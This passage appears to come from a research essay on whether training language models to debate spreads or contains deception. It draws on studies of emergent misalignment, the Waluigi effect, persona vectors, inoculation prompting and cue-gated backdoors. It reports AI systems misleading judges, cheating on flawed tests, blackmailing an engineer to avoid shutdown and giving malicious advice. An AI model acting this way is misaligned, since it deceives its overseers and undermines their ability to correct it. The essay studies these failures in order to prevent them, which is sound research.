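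It is also unclear how much this applies to debate training. No counterweight is needed if the allowed change ε is at least δ‖v‖, and debate training can change a model considerably. For example, Arnesen and colleagues' debater beat its earlier self in more than four out of five matches. The theorem does not directly address elicitation either. A larger weight for Waluigi suggests that a prompt could bring it out more easily, but proving that would require a theory of how prompts change the weights.

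#### Bringing Waluigi out in order to suppress it

The second main result is more hopeful. Suppose a developer wants to make some set A of bad outcomes, such as lies, less likely. Training can push only in directions that the existing personas provide. Call the space of those directions S, and let g be the function that equals 1 − P(A) on bad outcomes and −P(A) on the rest. To a first approximation, the largest possible reduction in P(A) is

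ε · ‖projection of g onto S‖

The projection is the part of g that the available directions can reproduce. If no combination of personas separates lies from truths very well, the projection is small, and even the best use of the budget achieves little.

If the developer first brings out a Waluigi whose profile isn't already a combination of the others, S gains a new direction. Let u be the part of that profile perpendicular to the original S. The squared length of the projection of g onto S then grows by ⟨g, u⟩² / ‖u‖². In an invented example, the model lies 20% of the time, so g has length 0.4. If the original projection has length 0.24, a budget of 0.1 can reduce lying by 2.4 percentage points. If the new direction contributes 0.32, the total becomes √(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.4, and the same budget can reduce lying by 4 points. Lee and colleagues call this strategy shattering Waluigi, and they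 prove that it beats reinforcing Luigi alone whenever the new direction has some correlation with the bad outcomes.

The comparison makes the strategy look better than it is, because the theorem's budget covers only the suppression and leaves out the change from teaching the model to lie, which is probably large. The strategy also helps only if the bad persona is new. If Waluigi is already one of the model's personas, as in the example where Luigi's rise strengthens it, then S already contains its direction and bringing it out gains nothing. This may well be true of a model pretrained on plenty of fiction.

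Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found these personas in any real network. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model, which needn't correspond to anything a person would recognize as a character. Treating the theorems as a baseline seems right, because they make the assumptions behind the Waluigi effect much clearer but provide little evidence that it happens.

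### Whether debate suppresses what it brings out

Debate training does the first half of what the shattering strategy requires, because the network spends much of its time arguing for falsehoods. This training serves another purpose, so ignoring the effort it takes is more defensible here than elsewhere. The important question is whether anything then suppresses the lying persona.

Training in an assigned-side debate does very little to suppress deception, since the update suppresses only clumsy lies and reinforces persuasive ones. A proposer-critic debate discourages deception better in the proposer, who usually loses reward by defending a wrong answer. The critic has no similar incentive to stop attacking correct solutions. If the two roles share weights, the same training run may therefore suppress deception under the proposer's prompt and reinforce it under the critic's.

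Designers could add the missing step after debate training by giving the model the prompts under which it learned to mislead and rewarding it for admitting that the other side is right. The step would have to wait until then because it would ruin the model as an opponent, and further debate training might undo it. Losing the opponent would matter little if the designers only want the proposer's answers.

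Ordinary honesty training seems a poor substitute. Suppose the liar speaks only after a debate prompt and behaves like the honest persona everywhere else. In everyday conversations, the two characters then write the same replies and earn the same rewards, so the update that should weaken the liar is zero. It is therefore hard to see how training on everyday conversations could remove a hidden antipode, for the same reason it was hard to see how training could create one.

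## Evidence that trained traits spread or reverse

Everyday honesty training may miss a dishonest character that a model adopts only in debates, so it matters whether debate training produces one. It might do so in two ways. The first is spread, where a model trained in one narrow kind of misconduct also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The second is reversal, known as the Waluigi effect, where training a model to be honest makes it easier to turn into a liar. A model that argues both sides runs both risks, because the dishonesty it practices when defending wrong answers could spread, and defending right answers could make the opposite character easier to bring out.

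Researchers have tested both ideas, but on models trained with code, advice, stories and ordinary conversations. We can apply their results to debaters only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

### Bad conduct that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) several well-behaved language models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each followed by code with a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code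 presented as educational material, so it depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

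In a similar experiment, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, thirty times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% of answers from models trained on good advice in the same fields. This is strong evidence that narrow misconduct can spread, at least for this kind of training.

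### The characters behind it

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, so researchers can add or subtract it while the model is writing. They picked the 1,000 features, out of about 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after the bad training, and tested the effect of each.

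The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

Their explanation is consistent with viewing a model as a mixture of characters, some of them bad. The bad characters are more likely to give harmful advice, so strengthening them is an easy way to fit the training examples, and this also brings out their other habits.

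Reinforcement learning had the same effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which conveys far less than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, probably because the model already has some representation of it. Some of the trained models called themselves "AntiGPT" or described a "bad boy" persona in their private reasoning. The result supports one premise of Nardo's argument, that a bad character takes little information to pick out, but it doesn't show that training in good conduct makes one easier to pick out.

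Vetter and colleagues found features like these in their four models. When they added a single feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 model, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful training. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did.

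That result is unfavourable for debate, because a debater arguing for a falsehood writes the argument as its own response to an instruction. This is closer to the training data that worked than reading about someone else making the argument. Stories may still have some influence, since *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants pick up traits from story characters who resemble them.

However, saying false things and acting like a villain seem to be partly separate inside these models. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts. Adding a different feature, which responds to sarcasm and satire, did make it less accurate. A debater could therefore become more willing to say false things without becoming villainous in other ways, and a test for villainy alone would miss the change.

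### How much a debater resembles a bad adviser

Assigned-side debate looks more like the insecure code requested for educational purposes than the insecure code that caused broad misalignment. The prompt openly asks for one-sided argument, and the judge knows that one debater is defending a wrong answer. If models generalize from the reason for a behavior, as the educational control suggests, then training a model to argue an assigned side should affect its other behavior much less than training it to give bad advice.

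Kenton and colleagues told their critics to be honest brokers, but the critics attacked correct solutions. This is a worse case because the critics broke their instructions, which makes them more like the models that learned to hide flaws in code.

The rewards also differ. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments, a character that was wrong on purpose would have earned the highest reward. The same character would do badly in debates because it would sabotage its own case whenever it had to defend the right answer. Debate rewards a model for being convincing on both sides, so it fits the character of an advocate better than that of a villain.

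Other comparisons are less reassuring. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. About a third of the speeches by the models Arnesen and colleagues trained defended a false answer that the model wouldn't have chosen. Debate also selects for subtle falsehoods, since obvious ones would lose. A third would be enough to worry about if the judge and the debate format made no difference to what the model learned.

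The format probably matters, because *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that asking for a trait during training can suppress it later, when the request is absent. On balance, training on assigned-side debate seems likely to spread less misconduct than training on bad advice. Prompting a model to be an honest broker while rewarding dishonesty seems more dangerous than using an openly adversarial prompt.

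In the mixing experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though misalignment still did not show up in behavioural tests. Researchers could check fairly easily by measuring similar features, and features related to deception, before and after debate training. They could also read the debaters' private reasoning to see whether it describes the speaker as a lawyer, a liar or nothing in particular.

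Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on the same number of correct health answers cut the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the general misconduct was easier to remove than the narrow habit behind it. If debaters behave the same way, a little ordinary training might remove any misconduct that had spread into everyday conversation but leave the habit of misleading judges largely intact.

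### Looking for a reversal

Lee and colleagues call the Waluigi effect an empirical phenomenon, often brought out by prompts or role-play. To measure it, researchers have to train a model towards a good trait and then test whether the opposite trait is easier to bring out than in a comparison model without that training. Jailbreaking a well-trained model isn't enough to show the effect, since the model might have been just as easy to jailbreak before the training.

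Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues made this kind of comparison at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote training conversations that reward fifteen good traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the model cited earlier and asks about it. A good answer retracts the claim and doesn't invent a new citation. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another model on standard tasks alone, using the same amount of computation.

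The first model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests and significantly worse on only three. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The researchers then tried to make both models misbehave, first with adversarial prompts and then by fine-tuning them on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with good-trait training resisted both better. Its behavior also worsened less during the harmful fine-tuning, so its advantage wasn't just due to a better starting point. Good-trait training made misbehavior harder to elicit, whereas the Waluigi effect predicts that it should become easier.

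Jagadeesh and colleagues say that isolating the source of this resistance will take more work. Their result can't rule out a hidden tendency to lie that some untested cue would trigger. But it is hard to reconcile with the general claim that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the core of this experiment with open tools. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B became more robust to prompts that assigned it an adversarial persona. Two other models benefited much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to limits in their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve. So the protection isn't guaranteed, but these results don't show a reversal.

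Some experiments that Wang and colleagues designed to study how misconduct spreads also bear on reversal. They gave the same bad training to ordinary models and to "helpful-only" versions that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made its opposite easier to bring out, the ordinary models should have become more misaligned than the helpful-only ones. Instead, safety training made no meaningful difference when the models learned from supervised examples, and the helpful-only models became more misaligned under reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because helpful-only models have also learned to be good assistants in other ways, and the helpful-only GPT-4o already gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts.

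OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a null result for both spreading and reversal. Between the text-prediction stage and later training, the researchers trained one model on about 230,000 synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, and another on the same number in which AIs behave badly. A third was trained on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

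On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the model trained on good documents gave the best answers and the one trained on bad documents gave the worst, as expected. In more realistic conversations, these two models did not differ consistently. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

One benchmark did look like a reversal, because the model given the bad documents scored higher than the one given the good documents. But both scored higher than the model given neither, and the model given the good documents did better on a blackmail test. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may make alignment questions more salient to a model. This seems a better explanation than an evil twin, since it also explains why the bad documents helped.

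*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) has a more suggestive design. Betley and colleagues trained a model on a good character's goals, then tested it under a cue for the character's evil version. Vetter and colleagues cite this work in warning that harmless-looking data can install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a cue. A hidden antipode would need this kind of cue.

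Even a complete change of character under such a cue would have two possible explanations. Training on the good version might have made the evil one easier to elicit, or it might only have identified the character, leaving the model to fill in the rest of the story from its earlier training data. Giving the same cue to a model without the good training would help separate these explanations. The second probably wouldn't apply to a debater, which has no famous story with an evil sequel. But if debate transcripts always pair an honest speaker with a misleading one, training itself could teach the model which cue goes with which role.

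Bad characters may also become easier to elicit if assistant training strengthens a model's response to persona prompts of every kind, without any special link between a trait and its opposite. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a short description of a person, such as their tolerance for risk, changes a model's answers. Training after the text-prediction stage multiplied the average effect by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model, and the effects generally kept their direction. In some models, then, assistant training could also strengthen the response to prompts for a liar. However, the study didn't test deceptive personas, and patterns from one model added little to predictions about another, so it is weak evidence about what a particular debater would do.

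### Whether honesty and lying share a direction

The Waluigi argument assumes that a network can reverse a trait cheaply, as if by changing a sign. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method that makes this idea easier to examine. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the method starts from a written description of a trait and produces a persona vector:

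v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

A single persona vector can't show whether honesty and dishonesty are opposite ends of one line. If the vector is computed from honest and dishonest answers, swapping the two groups only changes the vector's sign, so the method puts both traits on one line by construction. Comparing honest and dishonest answers separately with neutral ones would give two vectors, and the angle between them would show how close they are to being opposites. A follow-up to the persona vectors work extracts a vector for each end of the five standard personality traits, and the same approach should work for honesty.

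Suppose the honesty and lying vectors each have length 1 and point in opposite directions. Training that moves a model one unit towards honesty then moves it one unit away from lying, so pushing it into lying takes one more unit. If the cosine of the angle between the vectors is −0.4, the same training moves the model only 0.4 units away from lying. If the cosine is zero, the training makes lying neither harder nor easier to reach.

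Training a trait can make its opposite worse only if some cue flips the trait's sign. Such a cue would move a model at +2 on the honesty axis to −2 and a model at +3 to −3, so the model that had been more honest would lie more thoroughly. The flip would be no easier to trigger in that model. Experiments that add and subtract vectors only shift a model along the axis, so they provide little evidence about whether any prompt can flip a trait's sign.

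Other evidence suggests that good and bad conduct aren't opposite ends of a single scale. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best produced misalignment weren't always good at removing it. Strengthening the safety-related features that harmful training had weakened reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting the harmful ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.107. This was higher than chance, so the tests probably measure something in common, but good conduct doesn't seem to be a single trait.

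Training a model to argue both sides of debates could plausibly make it better at both careful use of evidence and misdirection, because improving one skill doesn't require weakening the other.

### How far good conduct carries over

If good conduct spread as readily as bad advice does, the speeches for right answers might offset the speeches for wrong ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that how readily good conduct spreads depends heavily on what the training contains. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could act unethically to achieve its goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

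Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the model's values and ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked as well as the temptation scenarios despite being 28 times smaller. The resulting model also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

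Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's null result, but Anthropic's documents described one character's values in depth and explained the reasons for its decisions, while OpenAI's described AIs choosing between good and bad actions in a narrow set of scenarios. The training and tests also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

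These successes may be exceptions. Lindsey (2026), who leads work on understanding models at the same company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Debate speeches for right answers look more like the transcripts that carried over poorly. In them, the model says true things because the prompt assigned them, and the reward doesn't favour explaining why honesty matters. Training on these speeches probably does little to make the model honest elsewhere. If so, the model also hasn't acquired a strong honest character from them that could be reversed.

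The bad half of the training could still have more effect than the good half. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, examples of harmful advice were enough to make models broadly misaligned, even with no discussion of why anyone would give it. But examples of secure code, also without explanation, were enough to reverse the misalignment. Models may move easily towards characters they already have, good or bad, and need richer training to acquire new ones.

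Changing the AI's name in one of the fictional scenarios also made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave much more often. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly detaching from the character that safety training had shaped. A debater called "Bob" or "Debater B" might detach in the same way, which would weaken its honesty during debates. Detachment might also keep some of what the model learns as Bob from affecting how it behaves under other names.

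One instruction in their experiments, the "ruthless" one, told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals and made it behave worse. Training on well-behaved responses reduced later misconduct more when this instruction was placed before them. The method resembles the strategy that Lee and colleagues call shattering Waluigi, which brings out a character and then trains against it. Assigned-side debate instead rewards whatever character the side prompt brings out.

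## Whether the debate prompt keeps deception contained

If the prompt that tells the model which side to argue brings out a deceptive character, leaving that prompt out may keep the character from appearing. A behaviour is gated if it depends on a cue like this, and it leaks if it appears without the cue. How well debate training gates deception depends on how much training with one prompt changes the model's behaviour with other prompts.

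### How training on one prompt reaches another

Under the update rule described earlier, a speech y with advantage A, written after a debate prompt x, moves the weights by η · A · ∇ log π(y | x), where η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the effect on some other reply y′, written after an ordinary prompt x′, is

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product is large when both replies depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a single-token version of this formula and credits it to Ren and Sutherland. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity term stayed fairly stable throughout training in an image-recognition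 example, but warns that extending the analysis to language models is not straightforward.

In a toy network, the log-odds of misleading the reader are a weighted sum of three features of the prompt: one that debates and ordinary chats share, one found only in debates and one found only in chats. In a version that keeps debates and chats mostly separate, a debate prompt has the features (0.1, 0.995, 0) and a chat prompt has (0.1, 0, 0.995), so their inner product is 0.01. In a version where they mostly share features, the prompts have (0.9, 0.436, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.436), and the inner product is 0.81. Before training, both versions mislead in 12% of debates and in one chat out of 10,000. Training then raises the log-odds of misleading in debates by 4, which increases the rate in debates to 88%.

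| Network and prompt | Overlap with debate | Rise in log-odds | Misleading replies per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate, ordinary chat | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Mostly separate, chat that asks for a one-sided case | 0.71 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Mostly shared, ordinary chat | 0.81 | 3.2 | 26 |

The middle row shows a prompt that partly activates the debate feature, with features (0.1, 0.7, 0.707). In this network, the gate holds almost perfectly for ordinary chats but still leaks for this prompt, because overlap varies between pairs of prompts within the same network. Even in the worst row, the leak is rare enough for a tester to miss.

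Within one layer of a network, the gradient at each token is the product of the incoming activity and the returning error signal. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the similarity of the activity multiplied by the similarity of the error signals. So what the network learns from one prompt should carry over most to prompts that put it in a similar internal state.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* measured gradients in one layer for two sets of training examples, one of them insecure code requested for teaching. Gradients often pointed the same way within a set and were often orthogonal or opposed between sets. This is only tentative support for the idea that a debate prompt can contain deception, because the measurement first subtracted an average gradient. That step may have removed a component common to all the examples, which would be the component that carries a habit from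 one context to the other.

### What the side prompt tells the model

Arnesen and colleagues published their evaluation prompts, and none of them instructs a debater to lie. The debater's prompt explains the game, names the answer to defend, and describes the debater as an intelligent AI whose goal is to win and whose every statement is backed by evidence and logical reasoning. The debater can see that only one answer is correct and that the judge can't read the story, but it has to work out for itself whether its own answer is wrong. The consultancy prompt, by contrast, explicitly states that the model's position is equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

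Several different cues are therefore available for training to attach a habit to:

| Cue | Share of speeches that have it | Where else it turns up |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the debate game | All | Almost nowhere |
| An assigned answer to defend | All | Requests for persuasive essays, or for reasons why a user is right |
| A goal of winning over someone who can't check | All | Sales, reports to busy readers, work that a grader scores |
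| The model's own view that its answer is wrong | About half | Any situation where lying would pay |

The cues in the first three rows always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and will probably give some weight to each. In the toy network, if three equally strong cues together raise the log-odds by 3, a prompt with only one of them still raises the log-odds by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Arnesen and colleagues also trained with several wordings of each prompt to make the model less brittle. This probably ties the habit more to the prompt's meaning than to its exact words, so a wider range of prompts can trigger it.

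A trick that helps only with wrong answers, like the false concession that Radhakrishnan noticed, must also depend on the fourth cue. That cue is unreliable in a weak model, which often can't tell that its answer is wrong.

Proposer-critic debates have two further problems. First, Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to attack correct solutions under a prompt that told them to be honest, so a request for honesty was among the cues present when misleading critiques earned reward. Second, designers plan to use the model in Alice's role after training. Alice's and Bob's prompts come from the same game and are probably more similar to each other than either is to an ordinary chat, so keeping Bob's deception out of Alice's answers would probably be harder than keeping it out of ordinary chats.

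### Asking for the behaviour

There is good evidence that framing can contain a behaviour. In October 2025, two groups independently described a method they both called inoculation prompting. The designers openly ask for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then drop the request when they use the model.

In their *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals. Using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment sharply reduced it in all three. The instruction has to describe the behaviour, since a similarly worded placebo prompt that mentioned writing code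 but not writing flawed code did not help.

Tan and colleagues found that even a name can sometimes contain a trait. They first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then contained Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much less effective at containing capitals. So a debater's name could help contain deception, though not dependably.

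One suggestion is that the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, so training has less to change. Raising a behaviour's probability from 1% to 99% is an increase of 9.2 in log-odds. If an instruction already makes it 90% likely, the increase to 99% is only 2.4, so any weights shared with other prompts move about a quarter as far.

The same arithmetic suggests that the side prompt should keep one-sidedness within the debate fairly well, but fabrication less well. A model told to "Defend answer B" argues for B almost every time, even before training, so it has little left to learn about taking a side. It rarely invents quotations before training, and the prompt doesn't ask for them, so nearly all of the increase has to come from training.

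The second *Inoculation Prompting* paper, by Wichers and colleagues, supports this reasoning. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually contained it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a model without instruction training ignored the prompts, so the rule couldn't be used. Their most relevant experiment trained a model on persuasive but abusive replies from an internet forum where people argue about each other's opinions. Asking for abuse during training made the model less abusive afterwards and slightly more persuasive. This is roughly what debate designers hope for, since they want to keep the skill at argument without the bad conduct.

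But the wording can matter a lot. In a test of flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. A side prompt is closer to "respond as if", because it asks for speeches and doesn't ask the model to treat the answer as true.

Both groups used supervised examples, whereas debaters learn from rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), rewarded models on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly, and an inoculation prompt reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%.

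Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass, and their models learned to cheat nearly every time. Learning to cheat without an inoculation prompt made the models more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

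They also tried changing the model's beliefs beforehand instead of changing the prompt, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described this kind of cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model came to endorse that view, even when challenged, yet after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. So teaching a model in advance that debaters may honourably argue for falsehoods might not contain deception, even if the model seems to agree.

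*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two small models cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle when the training instruction was present and almost never when it was removed. The paper concludes that the models had not deeply internalized the behaviour, but testing with and without the instruction can't show what happens under prompts in between.

An inoculation prompt for debate might tell both debaters to win by any means, including misleading the judge. Both would need the prompt because nobody knows which answer is false on the questions that matter. Riché and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning such a prompt can also lead a model to try bad strategies more often. Designers would therefore be accepting worse debates in order to contain deception better.

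### Leaks

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Their results weaken one of the more reassuring comparisons for debate, the finding that training on insecure code was harmless when the code was requested for teaching. They repeated that training with GPT-4.1 and again saw almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they put those questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. At least in some models, then, an openly stated, legitimate purpose can confine misalignment to prompts that resemble the training prompts instead of preventing it.

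Their experiment with deliberate lies is the closest to a debater told to argue falsely. The system prompt asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful replies to everything else. After training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confident wrong answers, they asked it open-ended questions unrelated to trivia. With the training prompt in place, 21.6% of its replies were misaligned if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When trained on its own wrong answers, it showed no misalignment under a similar but harmless prompt or under one asking for right answers. Training had changed the model's general conduct when the training prompt was present, even though that prompt asked for good behaviour outside trivia.

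Debaters mostly learn from their own speeches, so the lower figure is the better guide. Private reasoning may help too. When DeepSeek-V3.1's training examples included the reasoning behind each lie, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned under the training prompt, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed that reasoning. But learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a related test, and none of these experiments used rewards or an opponent. Debate also selects for lies subtle enough for a judge to believe.

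It can be hard to guess which prompts will trigger misalignment. After inoculated training on insecure code, prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" made GPT-4.1 misaligned, although they had no such effect on the original model. Tan and colleagues had already found the same effect with "You write secure code". If words about honesty can trigger misalignment even when the training prompt never mentioned honesty, the risk seems greater for critics that misled judges under an explicit instruction to be honest.

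Mixing in ordinary data can also accidentally teach a model to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Arnesen and colleagues mixed 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples with the speeches in their first stage of training to keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions. This probably protected its everyday behaviour and also gave it a clear contrast between debates and everything else.

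Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found a way to predict which prompts will bring out behaviour that a model learned under a different prompt. They trained Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice under the malicious-assistant prompt and then tried many other prompts. The 7-billion-parameter version gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For each new prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer and compared it with the average activity during training. The similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. For a model trained to write in capitals, similarity of wording was not a useful predictor, with a correlation of −0.24,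 compared with 0.90 for internal similarity.

The result is only correlational, but it is what we would expect from the gradient account, since similar internal activity is one of the two factors in the overlap. Based on this result, researchers could record a debater's activity under its debate prompts, find the everyday requests that produce the most similar activity, and check those first for deception. "Argue that my landlord is in the wrong" would be a good candidate.

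A trigger that no ordinary prompt contains might confine bad behavior more tightly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested this with an invented word. The researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave when the word is present, then trained it on risky advice with the word in the prompt. Without the word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that saw the same prompts but not the documents. The model still misbehaved without the word when prompts resembled those used in training. The method did not work reliably in a smaller or a larger model, and it did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting. One advantage is that developers can prevent the model from writing the word itself and so triggering the behavior.

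Riché and colleagues train a small set of removable weights, called an adapter, to show the unwanted trait. They keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. In their tests, the basic version left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, though it tended to preserve less of the behaviour they wanted to keep. Applied to debate, this would mean giving the model a disposable capacity for lying before training it to win, so that the training is less likely to build that capacity into the weights designers keep. No one has published a test of this with debaters.

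### Whether a debater believes its own case

Playing a debater might also change what the model takes to be true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and looked for signs that the models had adopted those figures' mistaken beliefs. They used truth probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probe scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

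| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false beliefs towards "true" | How often the model stood by them when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from a character's own era, and the last row mostly concerns false claims about historical atrocities. Simply prompting the model to play a character also barely changed its probe readings. The probes may track how plausible a statement sounds more than whether the model believes it, but the two kinds of evidence roughly agree.

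A debater that is only prompted to argue a side, like those of Khan and colleagues, therefore probably still represents the wrong answer as wrong while arguing for it. This fits the barrister reading. If so, the model is knowingly misleading the judge, but it has also kept the knowledge it would need to answer honestly later.

Trained debaters are harder to classify. The deeper character training used preference optimization, as Arnesen and colleagues did, followed by training on the character's descriptions of itself. But a historical figure holds the same beliefs in every example, whereas an assigned-side debater defends both answers to each question, so its training doesn't push consistently towards any one falsehood. Assigned-side debate should therefore distort particular beliefs less. Training a model to argue only one side may be worse. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained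 came to accept more of their own fabrications.

The challenge test would be misleading for a debater. The test consists of asking the model whether it is sure and mentioning that many experts disagree. Debaters face opposition in every second-round speech and lose reward if they give way, so training could teach them to hold their ground whatever they believe. Probes would be more informative than whether the model stands by its answer.

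### Whether the assistant takes after the debater

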